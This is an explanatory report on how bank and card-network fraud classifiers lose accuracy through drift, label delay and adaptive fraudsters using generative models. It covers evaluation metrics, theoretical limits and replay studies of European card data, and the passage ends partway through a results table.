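# How transaction fraud classifiers degrade when adversaries use generative models

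## How banks screen transactions for fraud

Transaction fraud detection is the identification of the few payments passing through a bank or card network that a criminal made or caused. Banks combine hand-written rules, statistical models and human investigators to do this. The statistical model is usually a fraud classifier, which is trained on past transactions whose outcomes the bank knows and scores each transaction by how likely it is to be fraudulent.

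Banks screen enormous numbers of transactions, and only a tiny share are fraudulent. *PersonaAgent* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper written largely at Visa's research arm, reports 329 billion Visa-branded payment and cash transactions in fiscal year 2025. In Europe, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) put fraud on locally issued cards at €1.3 billion for 2024 in their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. That was 0.033% of the value of card spending, and about 0.015% of card payments were fraudulent. Most card fraud happened in remote payments, such as online purchases, even though people make most card payments in person.

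Fraud classifiers tend to lose accuracy over time because customers change their habits, fraudsters change their methods, and banks often learn which payments were fraudulent only weeks later. Fraudsters can now also use generative models, which produce new data resembling their training data, such as text, images, identity documents and transaction records. Whether and how this makes classifiers less accurate depends a good deal on how banks screen transactions.

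### One payment, five layers

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a five-layer screening system modelled on the one the researchers' industrial partner ran. Suppose somebody has bought stolen card details and uses them to order a €300 phone from an online shop.

The payment terminal, or the payment page for an online purchase, screens the transaction first. Within milliseconds, it runs conventional checks on whether the card is active, whether the balance and spending limit cover the purchase, and how many attempts the user has made. In a shop, it can also check a PIN if the card has a chip. European banks often add strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a confirmation on the customer's phone. Many payments are exempt, and merchants outside Europe often do not use it, so a thief's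 order can pass this stage.

The bank next applies its transaction-blocking rules, which investigators write by hand as if-then statements. The rules use only the few facts available at the moment of payment. One rule might deny any internet purchase from an unsecured website. Blocking rules have to be fast and very precise, because each false alarm blocks a genuine customer's payment. The phone shop has a secure site, so no rule fires and the bank authorises the payment.

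The system then adds information about the card's history and applies the scoring rules. These are also hand-written, but they draw on more data and assign a score instead of refusing the payment outright. For example, one rule gives a fraud score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another payment on a different continent. Such rules can catch only patterns that investigators already know about and that are simple enough to write down.

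The fourth layer is the fraud classifier, which estimates the probability of fraud from all the inputs together, so it can detect combinations that no investigator has written a rule for. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. If the classifier gives the phone order a score of 0.97, among the highest of the day, the order becomes an alert, which the system passes to a human investigator.

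The investigator, who is the fifth layer, calls the cardholder and learns that they did not order a phone. The investigator labels the payment fraudulent, blocks the card and checks its other recent transactions for more fraud. The system then uses all of these labels as training data.

In this design the classifier runs after authorisation, so it protects the next payment on the card but not the one that triggered the alert. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, an online textbook chapter built on the same scheme, says some newer systems skip the investigator for very high scores and text the cardholder directly. Many systems also now run the classifier earlier. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that every card payment at the payment company Ant International triggers a scoring request and must be decided within 250 milliseconds.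 Visa sends its own risk score to the cardholder's bank, which then approves the payment, declines it or follows up with the customer.

### Features, scores and thresholds

A classifier's inputs are called features. Raw features describe the payment itself, such as the amount, the time, the merchant, whether the card was present, and whether the buyer entered the right security code. Aggregated features, such as average spending or payments per hour, are computed from the history of a card, account or merchant. One card-fraud model in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) uses 14 features, including the age of the account and the merchant's past fraud rate. According to Visa (2024), its scoring service uses more than 500 attributes and two years of account history.

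Classifiers rely on aggregated features, which summarize a card's past transactions, for much of their ability to detect fraud. A €300 phone is an ordinary purchase in general but an unusual one for a card that has only bought groceries and train tickets. A thief can choose the amount and time of a purchase but cannot change what the cardholder bought last month, and usually does not know what that was. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) points out that this dependence on past use gives an attacker fewer options than someone who can alter every pixel of an image.

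Banks turn a fraud score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold, and many use two. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) formalises a scheme in which the bank approves payments that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one and sends the rest to an analyst. Lowering a threshold catches more fraud but also raises more false alarms. In the other common arrangement, the bank fixes its workload, ranks the day's payments by score and acts on as many of the highest-scoring ones as that workload allows, whatever their scores.

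### Why accuracy misleads

About 0.2% of payments were fraudulent in the transaction data that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied. A classifier that labeled every payment genuine would be 99.8% accurate on those data but catch no fraud, so accuracy is close to useless as a measure here. More useful measures are the detection rate (also called recall), which is the share of frauds that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of genuine payments that it flags by mistake.

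Take one million payments, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and a classifier that detects 80% of fraud with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 1,600 of the frauds. It also flags 1% of the 998,000 genuine payments, which is 9,980. Of its 11,580 alerts, fewer than one in seven is a fraud. In general, if π is the share of payments that are fraudulent, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

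precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

and because π is so small, f dominates the result. The table varies the false-positive rate and then the amount of fraud.

| One million payments | Frauds flagged | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 frauds, nothing flagged | 0 | 0 | – | 99.80% |
| 2,000 frauds, d = 80%, f = 1% | 1,600 | 9,980 | 13.8% | 98.96% |
| 2,000 frauds, d = 80%, f = 0.1% | 1,600 | 998 | 61.6% | 99.86% |
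| 150 frauds, d = 80%, f = 0.1% | 120 | 1,000 | 10.7% | 99.90% |

The classifier in the second row is less accurate than flagging no payments at all. The last row uses the fraud rate for all European card payments. Precision is much lower there than in the row above, even though the two classifiers are equally good at telling fraud from genuine payments.

Real systems need false-positive rates well below 1%. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European retail bank's classifier that handles about 4.2 million payments a day, of which 0.08% are fraudulent. In testing, the classifier had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.83. If those results hold on daily traffic, it flags about 3,900 payments a day, including about 1,100 genuine ones. This is a false-positive rate of roughly 0.03%, or one genuine payment in 3,700.

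Detection rates from different systems are hard to compare, though. Ant International lets its classifiers intervene on only 0.5% of payments. Han and colleagues report that, in a live comparison in summer 2026, the 0.5% of payments scored highest by Ant's newest model included 29.8% of those later confirmed as risky, compared with 7.4% for its older decision-tree model. The European bank's detection rate is nearly three times that of Ant's newest model, but this doesn't show that its classifier is nearly three times as good, because the two companies face different fraud, count it differently and tested in different ways. Showing that a classifier has degraded requires comparing it with its own earlier performance, or with another classifier on the same payments.

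Researchers often report AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen fraud higher than a randomly chosen genuine payment. The European bank's classifier has an AUC of 0.974. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues object that AUC depends on the ranking of all payments, while investigators check only the highest-ranked ones. They assumed, in agreement with their industrial partner, that investigators could check 100 cards a day, when the stream averaged around 180,000 payments a day.

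Alert precision is the share of investigated alerts that turn out to be fraud. If investigators check k alerts and find TP frauds among them, alert precision is TP / k. An investigator who phones a cardholder reviews the whole card, so it makes sense to count cards instead of payments. If investigators check 100 cards on a day when 50 cards are fraudulent, and catch 40 of the 50, the precision is 40/100 = 0.4. Even a perfect classifier could have reached only 0.5, because only 50 cards were fraudulent. Dividing by this maximum gives a normalised precision of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

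The normalisation matters for any claim that classifiers are getting worse, because the raw figure can also fall when fewer cards are fraudulent. If only 20 cards had been fraudulent, even perfect detection would have scored 0.2, and the raw figure would have halved. A bank can calculate the normalised figure only much later, once it knows the day's true number of fraudulent cards.

### Where the labels come from

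To train or test a classifier, a bank needs to know which past payments were fraudulent. It can learn this from three sources, all of which are flawed.

Investigators supply the quickest labels. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), by Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com, reports that an investigation takes between a few minutes and a few days. But investigators see only a small share of transactions, and they can be wrong.

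Customers supply more labels when they dispute a payment they did not make. These labels take days or weeks to arrive because some customers rarely check their statements and the paperwork takes time. Disputes can also be false, as when a customer makes a purchase and then denies it, which the industry calls "friendly fraud." The payment processor Adyen named it as a growing threat in June 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found*).

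If nobody has complained about a payment after a set period, such as a month, the bank labels it genuine by default. This label is nearly always correct. When it is wrong, a fraud that both the classifier and the cardholder missed goes into the training set as an example of a genuine payment.

Blocked payments have no reliable label, because no one disputes a payment that never went through and the bank's suspicion of fraud stays unconfirmed. Tax and colleagues describe the standard remedy, a control group, in which the company approves a small random share of payments regardless of score and waits to see which turn out to be fraudulent. This gives clean data, but the company knowingly lets some fraud through.

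### Drift, delay and bias

Feature drift is a change over time in P(x), the distribution of a payment's features x. For example, people spend more every December, in different shops and at different hours, so a classifier trained on October's payments must score combinations of features that were rare in its training data.

Concept drift is a change over time in P(y|x), the probability that a transaction with given features is fraudulent. If a gang starts buying gift cards late at night, a payment with those features is more likely to be fraudulent this month than last, and the old classifier scores it too low. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any change in the transaction stream, including changes in customers' habits.

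Label delay, which some papers call verification latency, is the time between a transaction and the moment the bank learns whether it was fraud. Until then, the bank can't train on the payment or reliably count it as fraudulent or legitimate. Ant's live test ran until October 14, 2026 and included financial outcomes received up to October 25, so a customer defrauded on the last day had eleven days to notice and complain. The delay was the same for all the models, so their ranking is fair, but the absolute losses are probably higher than the test recorded.

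Labels that arrive quickly come only from transactions the classifier flagged, which creates selection bias. A classifier trained on these labels learns a lot about payments it already flags and very little about the rest. If a new kind of fraud scores low, no investigator reviews it, so no label arrives quickly to correct the score.

Retraining is the usual response to drift, but how often it happens varies widely. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a classifier that the bank updates at the end of every day. Fang and colleagues write that a release cycle at Visa typically lasts several months or more because each new version needs integration and validation, even though the behaviour of cards and merchants changes within weeks.

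### What generative models could change

Several families of generative model matter for fraud. A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other, one to produce fakes and the other to distinguish them from real data, until the fakes are hard to detect. A variational autoencoder learns to compress records into short numerical codes and rebuild them, and can then turn random codes into new records. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data step by step, so it can turn pure noise into a realistic image or table row. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it, and produces new text by doing this repeatedly.

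The last method also works on payments. TransactionGPT, one of the models Ant's engineers used for comparison, learns from sequences of transactions much as a language model learns from sequences of words. Banks and card networks build such models to improve detection. This report is about what fraudsters can do with generated material, which could hurt a fraud classifier in four ways.

A criminal group could shift the data that fraud classifiers use. It could use generated documents to open several hundred accounts in the names of synthetic identities, which are fictitious people assembled from real and invented details. Software could then run each account like an ordinary household's for months before the first theft. This is mimicry, the imitation of genuine behaviour without any feedback from the classifier. The aggregated features of these accounts would look normal, so a normal history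 would become weaker evidence that a customer is honest. No matter who built them, all classifiers that rely on such histories would become less accurate.

A fraudster could also use a generative model for targeted evasion, which means choosing a transaction's details so that a particular classifier passes it. Lunghi and colleagues describe a crude version, in which a fraudster with a supply of stolen cards makes many test payments and notes which ones go through. A generative model could use the earlier results to propose each new attempt, so that the fraudster wastes fewer cards. This kind of damage should be narrower, because a replacement classifier with different weak spots would undo at least part of the fraudster's work.

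A third possibility is bypass, where the deception happens before the transaction. For example, a customer gets a call from a voice that sounds like their daughter's, asking for money, and sends it from their own phone with their own password. The transaction looks genuine because the real customer made it from the usual device and location. According to EBA and ECB figures, manipulation of the payer accounts for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in Europe, though the figures don't measure how much of this involved generated material. Bypass can increase losses even if the classifier performs its trained task as well as before.

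Finally, generated material could corrupt the labels. If a fraudster has taken over the customer's phone number, a cloned voice could confirm the purchase when an investigator calls, and the fraud would enter the training set as genuine. A customer could also support a false dispute with a generated photograph of a broken phone, causing an honest sale to be labelled as fraud. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that fraudsters can do much harm through the training data, because they have no access to it and would have to inject an enormous number of transactions to move a model that learns from millions. That seems right for the genuine class, but the fraud class is far smaller. Among the million payments in the example above, 200 frauds mislabelled as genuine would be 0.02% of the data but a tenth of all the fraud.

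## What theory says about shifting data and responsive fraudsters

If a fraudster's payments had exactly the same distribution as genuine ones, no classifier could tell them apart. Real imitations are imperfect, and a simple inequality sets an upper limit on how much fraud any classifier can still detect. A similar argument shows why a bank that monitors its incoming data can miss even a complete change in fraud. Both results hold whether or not fraudsters react to the classifier. Researchers have used game theory to model how fraudsters react, but each model rests on assumptions that payments violate.

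### How much imitation can hide

Let P₁ be the distribution of features among frauds and P₀ the distribution among genuine payments. The total variation distance between them, TV(P₁, P₀), is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of payments. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. A classifier with a fixed threshold flags every payment in some set A, so its detection rate is d = P₁(A) and its false-positive rate is f = P₀(A). Therefore

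d − f = P₁(A) − P₀(A) ≤ TV(P₁, P₀)

This limit applies to any classifier. If imitation reduces the distance to 0.3 and the bank tolerates a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detection rate can be at most 30.1%. Among a million payments with 2,000 frauds, the best possible classifier would catch 602 frauds and raise 998 false alarms. More training data or a better model can't raise that limit. A new feature might, because extra information about each payment never reduces the distance and sometimes increases it.

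The inequality also means that a classifier's results set a minimum for the distance. The European retail bank described earlier had a classifier that detected 83% of fraud with a false-positive rate of about 0.03%, so the distance in its test data was at least about 0.83. Fraud there still looked very different from genuine spending, so closer imitation could make the classifier much worse. The true distance may be smaller, since the labels omit frauds that nobody noticed, and those are probably the best imitations.

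Detection can still be poor when the distance is large. Suppose a theft is only worthwhile above €500, and 5% of genuine payments are that large. Flagging every payment above €500 would catch all the fraud, so the distance is at least 0.95, but it would also flag 5% of genuine payments, too many for any bank to accept. If fraudsters copy genuine payments above €500 perfectly, any group of such payments is 20 times as common among frauds as among genuine payments. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% then catches at most 2% of fraud. In general, if fraud is indistinguishable from a share s of genuine payments, a classifier with false-positive rate f catches at most f/s of the fraud. Fraudsters can therefore evade most detection by imitating only some genuine payments, as long as s is much larger than f.

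The need to extract money makes that harder. A thief with a stolen card has to spend before the cardholder notices. One €500 purchase may blend into 5% of genuine payments, but five in an afternoon might match only 0.01% of genuine card histories. f/s is then greater than 1, so the limit no longer protects the thief. Aggregated features such as payments per hour detect this haste. The thief can take less or wait longer, but either reduces the profit.

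Spammers face the same trade-off. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, note that a spammer won't edit an email so heavily that it stops selling the product. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of a link to malware, which a spammer can't remove without defeating the purpose of the message. Generative models could weaken this constraint in payment fraud. If software can run several hundred accounts at little cost, each account can steal slowly and the total can still be large.

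### Why a change in fraud barely shows in the data

Banks that can't wait for labels often monitor the distribution of incoming payments instead, and treat a large change as a warning. This works poorly for fraud because there is so little of it. If fraud makes up a share p of payments, the overall distribution is

P = (1 − p)P₀ + pP₁

Now suppose that every fraudster switches to a new method with distribution Q₁ while genuine customers carry on as before. The new distribution P′ differs from P by p(Q₁ − P₁), so

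TV(P′, P) = p · TV(Q₁, P₁) ≤ p

When 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, replacing all of the fraud moves P(x) by at most 0.002. At the European card fraud rate of 0.015%, the limit is 0.00015. Ordinary changes in customer behavior move P(x) much more. If Christmas shopping raises the online share of payments from 30% to 31%, P(x) moves by at least 0.01. Collecting more data reduces random noise but doesn't remove this shift, because customers really have changed.

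A common measure of such changes is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts a feature into bins and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over the bins. If a feature has ten equally full bins and fraudsters move the whole 0.002 from one bin to another, the PSI is about 0.00008. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives 0.2 as the usual industry threshold for drift, which is 2,500 times as large. A finer monitor can do better if fraud is concentrated somewhere with almost no genuine traffic, such as a merchant that usually takes ten payments a month and suddenly takes 2,000, but fraudsters who imitate genuine traffic well avoid such places.

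A small change in P(x) can accompany a large change in P(y|x). A bank might process a million payments a month, including 1,000 late-night gift-card purchases, all genuine. If 500 of the bank's 2,000 frauds shift to this type of purchase the next month, the fraudulent share of these purchases rises from zero to a third, while P(x) changes by only 0.0005.

In the extreme case, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same, so monitoring without labels can't detect the change. Solozobov tested this on 1.37 million Lending Club loans by changing the outcomes and leaving the features alone. Four monitors tracked the features, the classifier's scores and two measures of its confidence. All four registered exactly zero change because their readings depend only on the features, either directly or through the classifier. A companion paper, Solozobov's *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*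 (2026), reports the same pattern on about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud dataset. The monitors caught every artificial change that involved the features and missed the changes in P(y|x) alone.

In the loan experiment, the artificial changes to the features raised the PSI by up to 1.84, over 20,000 times the 0.00008 calculated above. Success in detecting changes that large is weak evidence that a monitor would notice fraudsters switching methods.

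### Three models of a fraudster who responds

Methods for handling ordinary drift account for data that changes over time, but Dalvi and colleagues argue that these methods don't account for changes that depend on the classifier. They instead modeled the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and tested this approach on spam.

The spam filter is a naive Bayes classifier, first trained on email that nobody has tampered with. It scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail, and flags a message if its total score exceeds a threshold. The spammer knows all the scores. For each flagged message, the spammer finds the edits that would bring the total below the threshold with the least loss to the spammer, and makes them only if that loss is smaller than the gain from getting through. The filter is then updated using knowledge of the spammer's method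 and the losses from editing. For each email, it identifies the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that email, and includes their probabilities when calculating how likely the email is to be spam.

In one test, the spammer could add up to 20 words to a message. The ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the additions and all 481 afterwards, while the filter that anticipated the additions missed 93. The researchers also proved that if each change to a message either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible, the game always has a Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone. They did not prove whether this holds in general. When the two sides kept taking turns in the word-adding test, they never reached a stable outcome. Spammers added innocent-looking words until the filter stopped treating them as innocent,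 then dropped them, and the words became useful again.

Of the model's assumptions, complete information fails most clearly in payments. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic even for spam and instead studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer a linear classifier. A card thief usually learns only whether a payment went through, and the bank doesn't know the thief's costs. So the model probably exaggerates both the damage and the recovery, because the filter did so well only with exact information about how the spammer would respond.

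In Hardt and colleagues' model, the institution also moves first, but it publishes its classifier. The person being classified sees it and can change their features at a cost that both sides know. The institution doesn't need to know the true classification rule in advance because it can learn from labelled examples.

The motivating example is a school that uses the number of books in a family's home to predict a child's success. Suppose each book costs k and admission is worth 2, as in the model's payoffs. A family will buy up to 2/k books to reach the required number, so the school can respond by raising its requirement by 2/k. Families who would have met the old requirement honestly now buy any extra books they need, while the rest would have to spend more than admission is worth. The school therefore admits the same children as it would have without any gaming.

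Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best accuracy possible against people who respond optimally, for a broad class of "separable" costs. These are costs where moving from x to y costs max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. For general costs, even approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

The model can represent easier forgery as a lower k. Halving k doubles the distance people are willing to move, so the institution has to raise its requirement further. This solution relies on honest people changing their behaviour to meet the higher requirement, but genuine card customers don't rearrange their shopping to satisfy a fraud classifier. A bank that raises its requirement therefore declines more of their payments. The model of Dalvi and colleagues fits better, because it assumes that only the malicious side changes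 its behaviour.

Banks also keep their classifiers secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy isn't a robust defence, because details can leak and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions. They accept that it may sometimes be necessary. Several later papers relax the original assumptions. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), people have only probabilistic beliefs about the classifier, and the institution can choose how much to reveal. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) describes earlier work on a "price of opacity", the accuracy an institution loses by making people estimate its classifier instead of publishing it. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) doesn't require the institution to know people's costs, but still assumes that they respond optimally, which seems doubtful for a gang following instructions it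 bought from someone else.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) models how data shift in response to a deployed model, without modelling the individual fraudster. An institution deploys a model with parameters θ, and the data that follow have a distribution D(θ). The institution then repeatedly retrains on the new data and redeploys, without needing to know how D works or what anyone's costs are. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data that result from its deployment returns the same model.

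Their main theorem gives a condition under which retraining reaches such a point. Let ε be the sensitivity of the data, the most that the distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters. Let γ measure how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and β how quickly its slope changes with the parameters and the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that bound is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, where the loss has no curvature, the model alternates forever between two extremes even though a stable model lies halfway between them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence to stability however the data distribution D depends on the model, as long as the institution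 updates its model with an algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

A stable classifier isn't necessarily the best one. A bank could settle on a classifier that handles the resulting fraud as well as possible, even though a different classifier would have led to fraud that is easier to catch. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and best models are close together if the loss is strongly curved and the data respond only mildly to the model. I doubt either condition is safe to assume here. Random forests don't have a smooth loss of this kind, and a small change in a threshold could lead many fraudsters to exploit the same new gap.

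The framework includes strategic classification as a special case, and a later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), also counts adversarial attacks as an instance. But it assumes that D stays fixed, so that deploying the same model on two different dates produces the same data. Generative models break this assumption. If a new tool lets criminals forge documents that they couldn't forge last year, an unchanged classifier will face different fraud, and a bank that had reached a stable point may no longer be at one.

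### Which outcomes the bank gets to see

All three models say little about how the bank learns what happened. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, describe this with an "observation mask", which records whether the label for payment k is available at time t:

O_k(t) = 1[k + Δ_k ≤ t] · A_k

The first factor is 1 once the delay Δ_k has passed. The second, A_k, is 1 if a label ever arrives and 0 otherwise. Late and missing labels cause different errors. The bank still gets an accurate picture of the past if labels are late for reasons unrelated to the classifier or the outcome, but if the classifier's own decisions determine which labels arrive, the picture is wrong however long the bank waits. A random audit also leaves most payments unlabelled, but it selects payments to label without regard to their features or scores,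 so the labelled ones still represent the whole stream.

The framework extends the four settings in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021), where labels are immediate or delayed and complete or partial. The survey assumes the learner doesn't affect which labels arrive, but a fraud classifier does.

For example, the classifier described earlier catches 1,600 of 2,000 frauds among a million payments, with 998 false alarms. Investigators label only these alerts, so their labels include no missed frauds, and the detection rate calculated from them is 100%. Over the next few weeks, customers report 300 of the 400 missed frauds, which lowers the estimate to 1,600 out of 1,900, or 84%, still above the true rate of 80%.

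Now suppose fraudsters learn to evade the classifier, and its true detection rate drops to 60%. Investigators confirm 1,200 frauds instead of 1,600, and their labels still include none of the frauds the classifier missed. Fraud therefore appears to have fallen until the complaints arrive.

A random audit would reveal the problem but measure it imprecisely. If the bank determined the true status of a random 1% of the unflagged payments in the original example, nearly 10,000 payments, it would expect to find four frauds. Multiplying the count by 100 would, on average, give the correct figure of 400 missed frauds. But the count typically varies by about two, so the estimated detection rate could easily be anywhere from 73% to 89%.

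Prati and de Faria also propose estimating missing labels while the bank waits for them. Each unlabelled payment counts as fraudulent in proportion to the classifier's estimated probability of fraud, corrected using past labels. If the real label arrives, it replaces the estimate. The result is unbiased if the probabilities are accurate and if, among payments with the same score and decision, frauds and genuine payments are equally likely to have labels. Banks cannot assume either condition holds. Customers' fraud reports arrive before other payments are labelled genuine by default, so early labels for unflagged payments over-represent fraud. In the researchers' experiments, the method recovered the detection rate in some real settings but only partly corrected precision.

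A fraudster who responds to the classifier causes a more basic problem. If a new kind of fraud gets low scores, the method fills in the missing labels with low probabilities of fraud, so the bank checks its classifier against labels based on the classifier's own mistaken scores.

### Telling shift from targeting

Before blaming imitation or evasion for a classifier's decline, a bank has to rule out a change in how common fraud is. Prati and de Faria show that the detection rate and the false-positive rate don't depend on how common fraud is, provided that frauds and genuine payments each keep the same distribution of features. Precision does depend on it, as the earlier table showed, and so does the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate. In one of their simulations, the positive class shrank from 50% of the data to 5% with the classifier unchanged. The F1 score fell by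 0.49, while the detection and false-positive rates moved by less than 0.01.

If the detection rate really has fallen, untargeted shift and targeted evasion should leave different traces.

| What the bank examines | Untargeted shift | Targeted evasion |
|---|---|---|
| A separately built classifier, scored on the same payments | Loses about as much accuracy | Loses much less |
| Scores of the missed frauds | Spread across the low range | Bunched just below the threshold |
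| Timing of the decline | Unrelated to new versions of the classifier | Follows each new version |
| Retraining on recent labels | Helps little if fraud now resembles genuine payments | Helps until fraudsters adapt again |
| Earlier payments by the same group | No testing needed | Many small or declined test payments |

The comparison between classifiers is probably the most informative. A bank can score every payment with a second classifier that never affects a decision, so fraudsters get no feedback from it. Suppose the live classifier's detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, while the second classifier's falls from 78% to 73%. About 5 points of the decline would be common to both, and the other 15 would be specific to the live classifier. To avoid selection bias, the bank has to evaluate both classifiers on all the fraud that is eventually discovered.

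Even this comparison can mislead, because two classifiers trained on the same payments may share weak spots. An attack tuned to one would then also fool the other and look like a general shift in the data. Laboratory experiments have measured how often attacks on one classifier also work on another.

The two causes can also merge. Suppose a hundred gangs each try a different routine for imitating customers, without studying the classifier. They drop routines that get blocked and copy ones that work. After a few months, the routines still in use are the ones this classifier misses. Detection would decline again after each new version of the classifier, as it would under targeted evasion, even though no gang had deliberately chosen its payments to fool the classifier.

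The results of retraining are also ambiguous. Retraining can restore accuracy after an ordinary change in fraud, such as a move to new merchants, so a recovery doesn't show that anyone was targeting the classifier. If accuracy doesn't recover, fraud may have become indistinguishable from genuine payments, or the labels for the new fraud may not have arrived yet.

An experiment could in theory show whether a model's own predictions are causing drift, which ordinary drift detectors can't do. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that ignores the classifier for some incoming cases. It divides a feature's range into blocks, labels alternate blocks positive and negative regardless of the truth, and swaps the labels after a set number of cases. If people are responding to the predictions, more cases should appear in whichever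 blocks currently get the label they want.

The researchers added artificial drift of this kind to three real datasets. The test detected it almost perfectly in data on water quality and loans, except when the drift was very weak. In a set of 284,807 card payments, of which 0.172% were fraudulent, the test detected no drift at any strength, which they attributed to the rarity of fraud. A bank that ran the test would also have to approve some payments it believed were fraudulent and refuse some it believed were genuine.

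## Studies of real transaction streams

Most of the evidence that fraud classifiers decay comes from replays of old payments. Researchers feed a recorded stream to a classifier in date order, release each label only when a bank would have had it, and measure how well the classifier does each day. The customers and thieves in the recording are real, but they weren't responding to the classifier under test because it never blocked any of their payments.

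### Two kinds of labels, two classifiers

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues replayed 21.8 million online purchases made by European cardholders from September 2013 to January 2014, and 54.8 million made from August 2014 to May 2015. On each simulated day, the classifier ranked the payments, investigators checked the 100 riskiest cards, and the classifier was retrained overnight. The labels of all other payments arrived after seven days.

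The researchers trained one random forest on the investigators' few fresh labels and another on the far more numerous delayed labels, then averaged the two scores, instead of taking the obvious approach of pooling all the labels into one training set. They also tested an "ideal" classifier that no bank could build, since it received the true label of every payment from the past week without delay.

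| Classifier | Training data | Card precision, 2013–14 | Card precision, 2014–15 | AUC, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Average of the feedback and delayed-label classifiers | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 15 days of investigators' labels | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Ideal | All payments from the past 7 days | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Pooled | Feedback and delayed labels together | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
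| Delayed labels only | 8 days of payments, all at least a week old | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.94 |

Card precision is the share of the 100 checked cards that thieves had really used. The combined classifier had the highest card precision, above even that of the ideal classifier. The ideal classifier was the best at ranking the whole stream, as measured by AUC, because nearly all of its training data were ordinary payments. But investigators see only the top of the ranking, where the classifier has to tell fraud from genuine payments that also look suspicious, and their feedback consists of exactly such cases. In the pooled training set, the delayed labels far outnumber this feedback. Pooling did no better in 2014–15 than ignoring the feedback.

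The gap between the ideal and delayed-label classifiers is a rough measure of the effect of a week's delay. Both trained on almost the same number of days, but the delayed-label classifier's data was a week older, and its card precision was about a sixth lower in both streams. Some of that difference may not be due to drift, because thieves often use the same card on several days, so fresh training data can contain earlier frauds on a card that is still in use. The researchers removed the card number from the features to stop the classifier from memorising cards, but it could still recognise a card from its aggregated features.

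More investigators would help somewhat. With a 15-day delay, the combined classifier reached 40% of the best possible card precision in the 2013–14 data when investigators checked 100 cards a day, and 48% when they checked 300.

### How much a classifier loses if nobody updates it

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested for drift by comparing a delayed-label classifier trained once with one retrained every day. In the version of the test with a 15-day delay, the updated classifier did better, averaging 0.24 against 0.20 for the static one in 2013–14 and 0.24 against 0.23 in 2014–15. Both differences were statistically significant. They write that the static classifier "outperforms" the updated one over time and that this confirms drift, but "outperforms" must be a slip, since drift should hurt the classifier that never adapts.

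The second difference is small. Over almost ten months, a classifier trained on only 15 days of payments found nearly as many defrauded cards as one retrained every night on delayed labels. The averages include the early weeks, when the two performed almost identically, so the gap was probably larger by the end. Even so, adding investigators' feedback raised card precision from 0.24 to 0.38, a far bigger change than daily retraining on delayed labels produced.

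To create a sharper change, the researchers built ten short streams, each joining two non-consecutive months so that the data changed abruptly in the middle. Card precision fell by 7.7% after the join for the combined classifier and by 12.5% for the delayed-label one. These losses are relative, so a fall of 12.5% would take a precision of 0.24 to 0.21.

However, they measured these losses in raw card precision, without adjusting for the number of defrauded cards. In the 2014–15 stream, every classifier's precision peaked in February 2015, the month with the most defrauded cards, and was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest. Both classifiers faced the same fraud, so the gap between 7.7% and 12.5% is better evidence than either figure alone.

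An earlier study shows how much such results vary. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues made three transaction streams by joining months from 2013 and 2014, and reported the precision of 100 daily alerts before and after each join.

| Months joined | Combined classifier | Delayed labels only |
|---|---|---|
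| September 2013, August 2014 | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.29 → 0.54 |
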